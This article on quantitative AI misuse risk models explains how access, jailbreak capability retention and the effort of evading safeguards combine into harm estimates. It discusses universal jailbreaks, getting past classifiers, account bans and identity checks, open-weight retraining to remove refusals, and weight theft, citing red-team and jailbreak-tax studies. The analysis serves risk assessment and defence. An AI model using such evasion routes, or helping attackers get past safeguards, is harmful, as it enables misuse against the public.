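# How evidence about jailbreaks and model weights informs estimates of who can misuse an AI model

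## Capability and access in a misuse risk model

A misuse risk model is a quantitative estimate of the harm that people could cause with the help of an AI system. A developer deciding whether to release a system, or a regulator deciding what to require of it, wants to know how many more attacks would succeed each year and how much damage they would do. Most of the existing work concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. (AI researchers also call the system itself a model; "risk model" always means the estimate.)

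An estimate of who can misuse an AI model needs two inputs, capability and access. Capability is what the model can do for an attacker when it complies fully with their requests. Access is whether the attacker can get that help, since developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. Researchers measure capability and access with different tests, and a good measurement of one is a poor guide to the other.

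### The basic equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the risk from each kind of attack by multiplying four numbers: how many actors would try it, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. They first estimate all four numbers for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimate them again with AI. The difference between the two resulting risks is the marginal risk from AI. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It tentatively found that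 AI raised the total risk in seven of them, and that none of the four factors accounted for most of the rise.

These estimates largely assume access. For example, Murray and colleagues ask their experts how likely a cybercrime group "with full access to this LLM" (a large language model) would be to develop a certain type of malware. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of self-spreading malicious software, similarly estimates that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop the necessary exploits. This leaves open whether a quarter of them could get a capable model to help.

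The access parameter answers it. It is the probability that a given kind of attacker obtains a model's dangerous help, within a stated time and budget. With that factor included, the expected added harm per year is

$$\Delta H = \sum_i N_i \times a_i \times (p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}) \times h_i$$

The sum runs over threat actor classes, groups of possible attackers with similar skill, money and persistence, such as lone novices, organised groups or states. For class *i*, *N* is the number of attempts per year, *a* is the access parameter, the two *p* terms are the chances of success with and without the model's help, and *h* is the harm per success. The difference in brackets is the uplift, which is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success compared with the other tools available.

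Access multiplies the uplift rather than the whole chance of success, because an attacker who fails to get the model's help can still go ahead without it. If *a* is the probability of getting that help, and *p*(with) and *p*(without) are the chances of success with and without it, an attempt succeeds with probability *a* × *p*(with) + (1 − *a*) × *p*(without). Subtracting *p*(without), the chance that existed anyway, leaves an added risk of *a* × (*p*(with) − *p*(without)).

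Suppose that one class of attackers makes 100 attempts a year, and that an attempt succeeds 5% of the time with the model and 1% of the time without it. If every attacker has access, the model adds 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4 successes a year to the one expected without it. At $10 million of damage per success, that is $40 million of added harm a year. If only 10% of attackers have access, the model adds 0.4 successes and $4 million of harm. A tenfold error about access therefore distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error about uplift, which is a reason to be wary of estimates that combine a careful measurement of capability with a guess about access.

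The equation makes two important simplifications. It holds the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed, although AI may well raise both. It also treats the people who get access as typical of their class, and they may not be. If the 10 attempts with access in the example all come from the most skilled attackers, who would succeed 6% of the time unaided and 8% with help, access adds 0.2 successes a year, half of what the class averages suggest. If they come instead from persistent amateurs who benefit greatly from the help, the class averages give too low an estimate. Dividing attackers into finer classes helps if there is data on each.

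### Why a low score on a guarded product is ambiguous

Suppose a tester puts 100 dangerous questions to a commercial chatbot and gets useful answers to three. The model may be unable to answer the rest, or it may be able to answer nearly all of them but refuse. A low score can mean that the model is incapable, well guarded, or both, while a high score requires a model that is capable and poorly guarded.

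The usual way to separate these cases is to repeat the test on a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to answer every request. If the helpful-only version also answers about five questions in 100, the product's low score reflects a lack of knowledge, and an attacker who defeats the safeguards gains little. If it answers 90, the low score is due entirely to the safeguards and will last only as long as they do. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must test both before and after they apply safety measures. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) asks companies to report both sets of results so that policymakers can make informed decisions.

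In the terms of the equation, tests of the helpful-only model inform *p*(with), while tests of the guarded product inform *a*. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, keep the inputs apart in just this way. Threat experts use capability tests to estimate how likely an attacker with the unguarded model is to succeed, and a red team, people whom the developer authorises to attack the safeguards in order to measure them, supplies the time it takes to get past those safeguards. (Turning that effort into a risk figure takes a model of its own.)

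### The layers of safeguards

Safeguards are all the measures that make it harder for users to get dangerous help from a model. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example uses several. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers, block those they judge dangerous and log the incident. The developer monitors the logs, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. Identity checks, known in the industry as "know your customer" or KYC, make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name. The developer also pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours to fix them.

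The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards against misuse into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, keep a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as bans and identity checks, keep that person off the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as bounties and patching, keep the other two kinds effective over time. This scheme leaves out security against theft of the model, which a full estimate of access must also include.

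When a model has layered defences, an attacker has to get past every layer that applies to a request, and keep doing so for as long as the project lasts. A prompt that gets one answer out of the model in a laboratory test may get an account banned in real use, but a ban does little to stop an attacker who can easily open a new account. Testing one layer alone can therefore make the safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. The AI Security Institute recommends evaluating components separately where necessary, then combining the results to assess how much the safeguards slow an attacker down overall.

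### Five routes to dangerous help

The most obvious route to misuse is for attackers to defeat the safeguards themselves on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and is available to customers over the internet. They look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The time or money this takes is the evasion cost. Some attackers can avoid part of the effort by posing as legitimate customers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that sophisticated actors may enter a programme for vetted users through front companies, compromised accounts or insiders.

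An attacker may also use a jailbreak that somebody else found. Clymer and colleagues note that once a product is on sale, far more people look for vulnerabilities in it than any red team could include, and that people who don't intend harm may publish what they find. Other people sell their jailbreaks. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most dangerous requests in a domain. Studies differ on what counts as "most", and Clymer and colleagues use a very strict standard, under which the method must draw the same response as unrestricted access would and be trivial to apply. Publishing such a method could raise access for a whole class of novices at once, whatever their individual skill, so a modeller cannot treat their chances of gaining access as independent.

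An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, which limits what any single company can achieve. Anterola and colleagues observe that a company's own protections do less good if its competitors do not adopt comparable ones. If an equally capable and poorly guarded rival exists, the modeller can count its help either as part of the attacker's access to dangerous capability or among the other tools available, which raises *p*(without), but not both. The first method suits a government that wants to know how exposed the public is, and the second suits a developer that wants to know what its own release would add. The choice of baseline can also change whether a model is judged dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by other companies do not make a new model look harmless.

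An attacker using an open-weight model does not have to go through a host. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. The developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that a user can switch off external filters and retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. Bans and identity checks cannot separate one kind of attacker from another when the weights are open. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open release exposes a model to every tier of actor at once.

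Lastly, an attacker can steal the weights of a closed model. A thief could then strip the safeguards from some of the most capable models in existence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful theft by a capable state might never become public.

An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, so the overall probability of access is at least as high as that of the easiest route. It is not the sum of the five probabilities, because the same person may try several routes.

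### Whose access, at what price and how soon

An estimate such as "access is 10%" is meaningful only for a specified actor, budget and length of effort. Clymer and colleagues give a usable specification, in which a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The access parameter would be different if the same person had a year, or the money to buy a working jailbreak.

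RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the most widely adopted scale of attacker capability. Its five tiers range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states. Zhang reports that the second tier can mean one proficient individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000. RAND designed the tiers to describe people who steal model weights, so Anterola and colleagues adapted them before applying them to people who use AI tools against third parties. Zhang prefers to describe an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.

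Company safety policies seldom describe the attacker precisely. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, a small developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Amazon specifies only "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and chemical weapons, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in either of the domains Zhang examined. This vagueness also makes tests harder to design. Zhang asks whether a model should get five tries at a question or a hundred, and a tester cannot decide without knowing how patient and well funded the attacker is.

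Access also comes in degrees. One attacker may get a full answer to every question, another may get garbled answers to half of them, and a third may get good answers for two days before the developer closes the account. Clymer and colleagues grade each response on a scale from 0, no help, to 1, as helpful as the model without safeguards. A modeller who wants a single probability must decide how much help counts as access. That depends on the task, because half the answers may be almost useless if the missing half includes a step the attacker cannot do alone.

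Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier, rather than a yes-or-no cut-off, to compare the harm under a given form of release with the harm under ordinary public access, which they set at 1. They multiply the share of actors who gain access by the capability those actors retain, the volume of work they can do with the model and their chance of escaping detection, then add a term for leakage. For a service open only to vetted customers, they suppose that 1% of the least skilled attackers and nearly all state attackers gain access. The resulting multipliers are 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.09 for state attackers.

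Anterola and colleagues apply the scheme to the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. They estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year and vetted access $0.32 billion, a difference of about 200 times for the same capability. They present the multipliers as their own untested assumptions, and some look doubtful. The multiplier for a public service with safety filters falls from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for states, although one would expect states to be better at getting past filters. They write that to replace the assumptions, auditors would need to measure how often identity checks pass the wrong person, how often jailbreaks succeed, how often attackers take over legitimate accounts and how well developers protect their weights.

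## Tests of models without safeguards, and how much a jailbreak recovers

Anterola and colleagues had to assume how much of a model's capability an attacker keeps under each form of release. Researchers can measure this for attackers who use a jailbreak by testing the model without safeguards, testing it again through the jailbreak and comparing the scores. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may still receive poor answers, and a risk model that leaves this out will overstate the harm.

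### How developers test a helpful-only model

Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests in the same process, so there may be no earlier version without refusals to go back to. As *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out, the developer then has to build a helpful-only model specially for testing. It should do at least as well as the released version on harmless topics. (With an open-weight model, outsiders can build such a version themselves.)

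Testers ask the helpful-only model exam questions, give it tools and longer tasks, or have people work on a problem with its help. All of these tests inform *p*(with), some more directly than others. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, someone still has to judge what that means for a novice's chance of producing a virus. A trial with human participants gives more direct evidence, and if it includes a group with only the internet, it also informs *p*(without).

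A helpful-only score is best treated as a lower limit on what the model can do, because better prompts or tools might raise the score. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers addresses this by requiring signatories to use testing methods that match the abilities of likely attackers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods can include giving the model tools or training it further. The Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, under the code, signatories should also give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks for both a version close to the final product and one without filters or safety training.

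Models labeled "helpful-only" sometimes still refuse requests. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", yet the models refused some requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not say how often they refused. If a model refuses one question in five and the tester marks each refusal as a wrong answer, the test understates *p*(with), and therefore the risk. Building a helpful-only model also creates a risk, because anyone who stole it would have no safeguards to remove.

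### Publishing results from before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI want both sets of results published because the right release decision depends on both. If the helpful-only model has no dangerous capabilities, its developer can probably release it in any form, including as open weights. Weak refusals are then mainly a warning about the next, more capable model. If the helpful-only model is dangerous but the product refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it as a hosted service, provided that it protects the weights and lets customers retrain the model only with very dependable safeguards. If the model is dangerous and the product's refusals are weak, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

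They illustrated this with four models in use in early 2025. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them even with safeguards in place. They then had an AI model turn the questions into more realistic dangerous requests, and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A tester who looked only at capability would have put the two in the same category. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, at 55% and 45%.

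The conclusion depends on the thresholds chosen. Bowen and colleagues treated 60% accuracy as too dangerous and 20% compliance as too lax, and they say both figures are arbitrary. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. The compliance figures are also weak evidence about access, because they reflect a person who makes a dangerous request and gives up when refused. An attacker with two weeks and some money would do better, so in the full paper Bowen and colleagues also call for separate tests in which people try to get around the safeguards.

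One objection is that a developer needs to show only that a model cannot help with an attack or that it reliably refuses to, not both. Anthropic was then relying mainly on the claim that its models were incapable, and Google on increased refusals. The FAR.AI researchers reply that both sets of results help with planning, since they show whether the safeguards are ready for a stronger model and how bad a failure would be. The risk equation suggests that showing incapability is the stronger argument. If the uplift is close to zero, the expected harm is small whatever the value of *a*, and the developer can reasonably stop there. Showing that a capable model refuses is not enough on its own, because *a* is never exactly zero and even a small chance of access to a very dangerous model may be unacceptable.

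Few companies met this standard in early 2025. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published both sets of results for o1, that Anthropic reported only on models without safeguards and Google only on models with them, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Reporting standards have since developed further for capability than for safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

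### Early measurements of the jailbreak tax

Even complete test results from before and after safeguards are added don't show how the safeguarded model performs once it is jailbroken, which is the case that most concerns a risk modeller. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a jailbroken model performs like the helpful-only model and found that it often does not.

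It is hard to grade an answer to a truly dangerous question, and outsiders rarely have the unguarded model to compare it with. Nikolić and colleagues got around both problems by making harmless questions forbidden. They took models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 family, instructed or trained them to refuse mathematics or biology questions, and then applied eight known jailbreaks. Because the questions had known answers, they could compare the jailbroken model's accuracy with that of the original model, which had never learned to refuse them. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

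$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Capability retention is 1 minus the tax, calculated only from the questions that the jailbroken model answered. This suits the risk equation because a refusal already counts as a failure of access. Counting it as lost capability too would subtract it twice.

The loss of accuracy varied enormously between jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the most damaging jailbreak cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Jailbreaks that got answers more often did not reliably get better answers. Harder mathematics did not clearly increase the loss, and larger models did not lose less. In a separate test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which relied on the model's own safety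 training, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

The wrong answers could look convincing. In one problem about a smuggler's pay, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation for an answer of 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20. A novice following dangerous instructions might not spot such an error, so a bad jailbreak could in principle leave an attacker worse off than having no model.

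### Why more capable models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a much less comforting result. The researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, and most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The test used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, covering factual knowledge, laboratory protocols and multi-step reasoning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten phrasings of the request and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

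The table gives averages over the five question sets, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. The last column averages the loss on each set, so it differs slightly from what the other two columns imply.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 52% | 24% |
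| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 57% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 68% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 69% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 84% | 76% | 8% |

Most of the remaining loss in the last row comes from one question set, on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. The average loss on the other four sets was under 4%. With maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat the unhindered Sonnet 4.5 on every question set, so even if jailbreaking a new model makes it less accurate, an attacker can still get more help from it than from an older model with no safeguards.

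If anything, these percentages understate the trend, because some of the accuracy left after a jailbreak is luck. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right. On one set of biology questions, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 55%, a loss of a third. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, it lost nearly half. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 3% on the same measure.

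Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the extra work that complicated jailbreaks make a model do before it can start on the question. Weaker models often fail at that stage, while stronger ones get through it with enough ability left to answer, although their answers still suffer more on questions that need long reasoning than on questions of fact.

The range of models tested probably explains part of the difference between this result and the finding that larger Llama models fared no better. The largest Llama model scored 83% on biology questions before any jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, on a similar set. Nikolić and colleagues may not have tested models capable enough for the tax to begin shrinking. The jailbreaks also differed. The heaviest losses in the earlier study came from methods that reworded the request, which may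 have changed what was being asked. Zhu and colleagues used fixed procedures that left the original question recoverable.

The baselines also differed. Zhu and colleagues compared each model's performance with and without a jailbreak, on harmless questions that it would have answered anyway. This measures how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers, which is only part of what an attacker would face. Most of their jailbreaks, for example, do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. They also studied only one company's models, and they assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to dangerous ones.

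In both studies, some jailbreaks reduced the model's capability very little. An attacker with several to choose from will keep the one that works best, so the average loss across all 28 overstates how much capability a skilled attacker loses. On the models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, the strongest attack in the study got past them in at least 92% of attempts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe. This conclusion carries some weight coming from Anthropic, which had relied on lost capability in its own safety argument a year earlier.

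### A trial with people

That argument was based partly on a small experiment in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The eight people in the control group had only internet search. Another eight had a helpful-only model, and the last eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak whenever the model refused. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric.

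The helpful-only group did significantly better than both of the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the control group, with no statistically significant difference. Taken at face value, these results mean that people using the jailbreak got almost none of the uplift that the helpful-only model provided.

This trial comes closer to the quantity in the risk equation than any set of exam questions, because it measured what people achieved and included a group without a model. But each group had only eight people, so a jailbreak that kept a third of the uplift could easily have gone unnoticed. Technical problems also delayed the jailbreak group at the start, and Anthropic gave those participants an extra day to compensate. The trial tested a single jailbreak on a model from 2025, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly. What Zhu and colleagues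 found about stronger models also makes it unwise to apply the result to a current one.

Anthropic made a second, less direct comparison using a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It scored the successful answers by how many of the important details they contained. Averaged over the eight questions, these answers contained roughly 70% as many of those details as a helpful-only model's answers. Most participants probably could have done better, because they moved on as soon as an answer passed. The figure therefore reflects where Anthropic set the pass mark more than the most that a jailbreak can recover.

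### Retention in the risk equation

Retention enters the equation as one more factor. If *r* is the share of the uplift that survives the jailbreak, the added harm from one class of attackers is

$$\Delta H_i = N_i \times a_i \times r_i \times (p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}) \times h_i$$

where *p*(with) still comes from the helpful-only model. If 10% of attackers gain access and the jailbreak keeps 60% of the uplift, the contribution is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, the same as if 6% of attackers had full access. In the earlier example of 100 attempts a year, where access for 10% of attackers added 0.4 successes, 60% retention lowers that figure to 0.24 and the added harm from $4 million to $2.4 million.

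The factor *r* refers to uplift, but nearly all published measurements are of performance, and a jailbreak can preserve a different share of each. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with a model without safeguards, 3% with a jailbroken model, and 1% with no model. The jailbreak preserves 60% of the performance but only half of the uplift, which falls from 4 percentage points to 2. This gap widens as the attacker's unaided chance of success rises. If the jailbroken model is no better than a search engine, it retains no uplift, even if it still answers most exam questions correctly.

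### When the linear shortcut fails

Multiplying by a single retention figure works if the value of help is roughly proportional to how much of it gets through. In many attacks it is not. If a task has ten steps and every one must succeed, a small loss at each step compounds. If the helpful-only model gets each step right 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of completing the task. A jailbroken model that keeps 90% of that accuracy gets each step right 85.5% of the time and has a 21% chance of completing the task, about 35% of the helpful-only model's chance. Even the 8% average loss of Opus 4.6 would grow to about 55% over ten steps if it applied independently to each.

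Some evidence from practice supports this. Zhu and colleagues also gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 a set of 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the exam questions. The researchers call the result preliminary because they adapted the jailbreaks to long tasks themselves, and a more skilled attacker might adapt them better. They did not test whether errors had built up from step to step.

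Errors compound much less if the attacker can check each step and try again. With three attempts at every step, the jailbroken model in the ten-step example would complete the task about 97% of the time. An attacker writing malicious software can often run the code and see immediately whether it works, but someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks for a result and not know which step went wrong. The same jailbreak could therefore retain most of the uplift for a cyberattack but little for a biological one. It could also retain more for an expert who recognises a bad answer than for a novice who doesn't.

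Averages can mislead here too. Suppose that 10% of attackers gain access to the model, and that the task has ten steps, allows no retries, and is nearly impossible without the model. If all of these attackers have a jailbreak that keeps 60% of the model's accuracy on each step, they keep only 0.6% of the uplift, which is equivalent to 0.06% of attackers having full access. If half of them have a perfect jailbreak and the other half have one that keeps 20%, the average is still 60%, but the result is equivalent to about 5% of attackers having full access. For long tasks, a modeller needs to know how many attackers can get the best jailbreaks, because the average quality of all known jailbreaks is a poor substitute.

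## Models that convert the effort of evading safeguards into risk

The number of attackers who find a good jailbreak depends on how long one takes to find and how long people are willing to look. Red teams can measure the search time, but a developer who learns that a jailbreak takes two weeks to find still doesn't know whether that would stop most attackers or only slow them down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that developers need to set thresholds on what they measure, and that those thresholds have to correspond to a level of risk.

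Clymer and colleagues use a hypothetical developer to show how the effort of evading safeguards can be converted into an estimate of risk. They treat safeguards as a delay. An attacker who spends time looking for jailbreaks makes slower progress on everything else, and some attackers will give up before they succeed. A modeller who knows how long the delay is and how long attackers will persist can then calculate the risk.

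### Measuring the effort

The developer first has experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards does not see the requests, since it could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Showing dangerous requests to a red team is risky, so the developer may use milder substitutes if it can show that they are just as hard to get past the safeguards.

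A red team of contractors and bounty hunters then tries to get the requests answered. The contractors earn a bonus for raising the measured risk, lose their place if they do much worse than their peers, and hold no shares in the developer. They can use anything a novice attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks bought on the black market. Unlike a real attacker, they can start with the easiest requests, and they receive a score for each answer, so they know when they have a good one. Both advantages make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

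Each red-teamer's results form a curve that shows how much time they spent on evasion to get a given number of requests fulfilled. The time rises steadily if they need a new trick for every request. A red-teamer who finds a reusable jailbreak spends a lot of time at the start and very little afterwards.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore lets them continue, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. If a new account takes two days to obtain and a red-teamer would have been banned three times, the penalty is six days. The second red team can't try illegal ways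 of getting an account, so experts have to estimate how much faster those methods would be.

Another problem is that the developer's daily retraining would hinder a red-teamer less than a real attacker. A red-teamer with a reusable jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any retraining. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day and might lose the jailbreak long before finishing the project. Clymer and colleagues solve this by also retraining after every three fulfilled requests, on the assumption that a novice would not benefit from more than three in a day.

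### Converting effort into risk

Experts on the threat supply most of the other inputs. They estimate how many attempts people make in a year, how much harm a success does and how long attackers keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, first for attackers with no AI assistant and then, using capability tests, for attackers with an unguarded one. The annual risk is

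$$R = N \times h \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per year and *h* the harm per success. (Clymer and colleagues write these as *a* and *D*, but *a* already stands for access here.) *T* is the time that an attacker puts in before stopping, *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) is its probability density, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. If half of them stop after 30 days with a 4% chance and half stop after 60 days with a 10% chance, the average is 7%, and 100 attempts a year produce seven successes.

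The added risk from releasing the assistant is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Equation 2 in the published version should give the risk with no assistant, but because of a misprint it contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant instead of the one the text defines for attackers with no assistant. As printed, the equation would make the added risk zero or negative for any release, because in this model a guarded assistant is never more useful than an unguarded one.

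The remaining curve is the chance of success with the guarded assistant, and it comes from the red team's results:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered so far. (This is not the retention factor, which is also written *r*.) *Q* is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded assistant, so *r*/*Q* is the number of days it takes to reach request *r* without safeguards. Those days include all the other work on the project, such as writing code or buying equipment. *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those *r* requests answered. The function *p*<sub>pre</sub> (short for "pre-mitigation") gives the chance of success after a given time with the unguarded assistant, and *p*<sub>post</sub> gives the chance with the guarded one.

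In words, an attacker who gets *r* answers from the guarded assistant makes the same progress as one who gets them from the unguarded assistant, but takes *E*(*r*) days longer. Red-teamers differ in skill, so *E*(*r*) is a random variable, and a full calculation averages over fast and slow evaders.

### Why a reusable jailbreak matters so much

Suppose an actor has 60 days and makes 10 requests a day. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the actor's chance of success is 4% after 30 days and rises linearly to 10% after 60 days. Without an assistant, it is 2% after 60 days.

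If evasion takes the actor an extra day for each day's worth of requests, *E*(*r*) equals *r*/10 days. The actor then uses up the 60 days when *r*/10 + *r*/10 = 60, which gives 300 requests, or 30 days of useful work. The chance of success falls from 10% to 4%.

If the actor instead spends five days finding one jailbreak that works on every request, *E*(*r*) is 5 however many requests follow. Then *r*/10 + 5 = 60, which gives 550 requests and 55 days of useful work. The chance of success is 9%, so the safeguards reduce the risk very little.

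The table adds two cases. In one, the reusable jailbreak takes 20 days to find. In the other, it takes five days, but the developer patches it after 10 days of use and the actor has to find another.

| Cost of evasion | Days of useful work | Chance of success | Added successes per 100 attempts | Share of uplift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10% | 8 | 100% |
| One reusable jailbreak, 5 days | 55 | 9% | 7 | 88% |
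| One reusable jailbreak, 20 days | 40 | 6% | 4 | 50% |
| Reusable jailbreak, 5 days, patched after 10 days of use | 40 | 6% | 4 | 50% |
| One extra day for each day's requests | 30 | 4% | 2 | 25% |

The last column corresponds to access multiplied by retention in the earlier risk equation. Every attacker in this model gets some help, but the safeguards delay it. When they add a day of delay for every day of requests, the expected harm is the same as if 25% of attackers had full access and the rest had none.

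A one-off delay also hurts impatient attackers most. A five-day search cuts the chance of success by a fifth (from 5% to 4%) for someone who would give up after 35 days, but by only a tenth for the 60-day actor. Delays that recur with every request add up for as long as the project lasts, so patience helps much less.

The table still understates the danger of a reusable jailbreak, because it is based on every attacker finding their own. For anyone who uses a published one, *E*(*r*) drops to almost nothing, so the top row of the table applies instead of the bottom one. A figure such as "40 hours to a jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many requests the jailbreak works on and how long it keeps working.

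### A sudden universal jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues simulate this situation. Attackers start their attempts on random dates, and at a chosen moment the safeguards fail completely, as if someone had published a universal jailbreak. The simulation tracks how the rate of successful attacks changes, averaged over many runs.

Attackers who are already under way keep their progress and speed up. Take an actor who has been losing a day to evasion for each day of requests. After 60 days their chance of success is 4%, the same as that of someone 30 days into a project with an unguarded assistant. If a universal jailbreak appears at that point and the actor carries on for another 30 days, their chance reaches 10%, compared with 7% if the safeguards had held. (The published pseudo-code appears to count the earlier progress twice, which would give 14%. That overstates the risk after a jailbreak,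 so it at least errs on the side of caution.)

Attacks of this kind take weeks or months, so the harm does not jump on the day of the jailbreak. In the illustrative run, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. Clymer and colleagues give the developer one month to respond by repairing the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restricting access to the assistant, which is fast enough in this run. But the three months depend on example values for the attackers' patience and success rates, and Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary.

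The month also starts only when the developer notices that the risk is rising, which may be well after the jailbreak appears. In the illustrative run, the developer has about two months to notice. It would probably learn of a jailbreak on social media in time, but it might not learn of one that a criminal group sold privately. This is a good reason for the hypothetical developer's policy of buying jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them.

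The simulation also assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as good as an unguarded one, which is pessimistic if the jailbreak makes the answers worse. Its assumption that publication does not prompt anyone new to attempt an attack is optimistic.

### Where the assumptions fail

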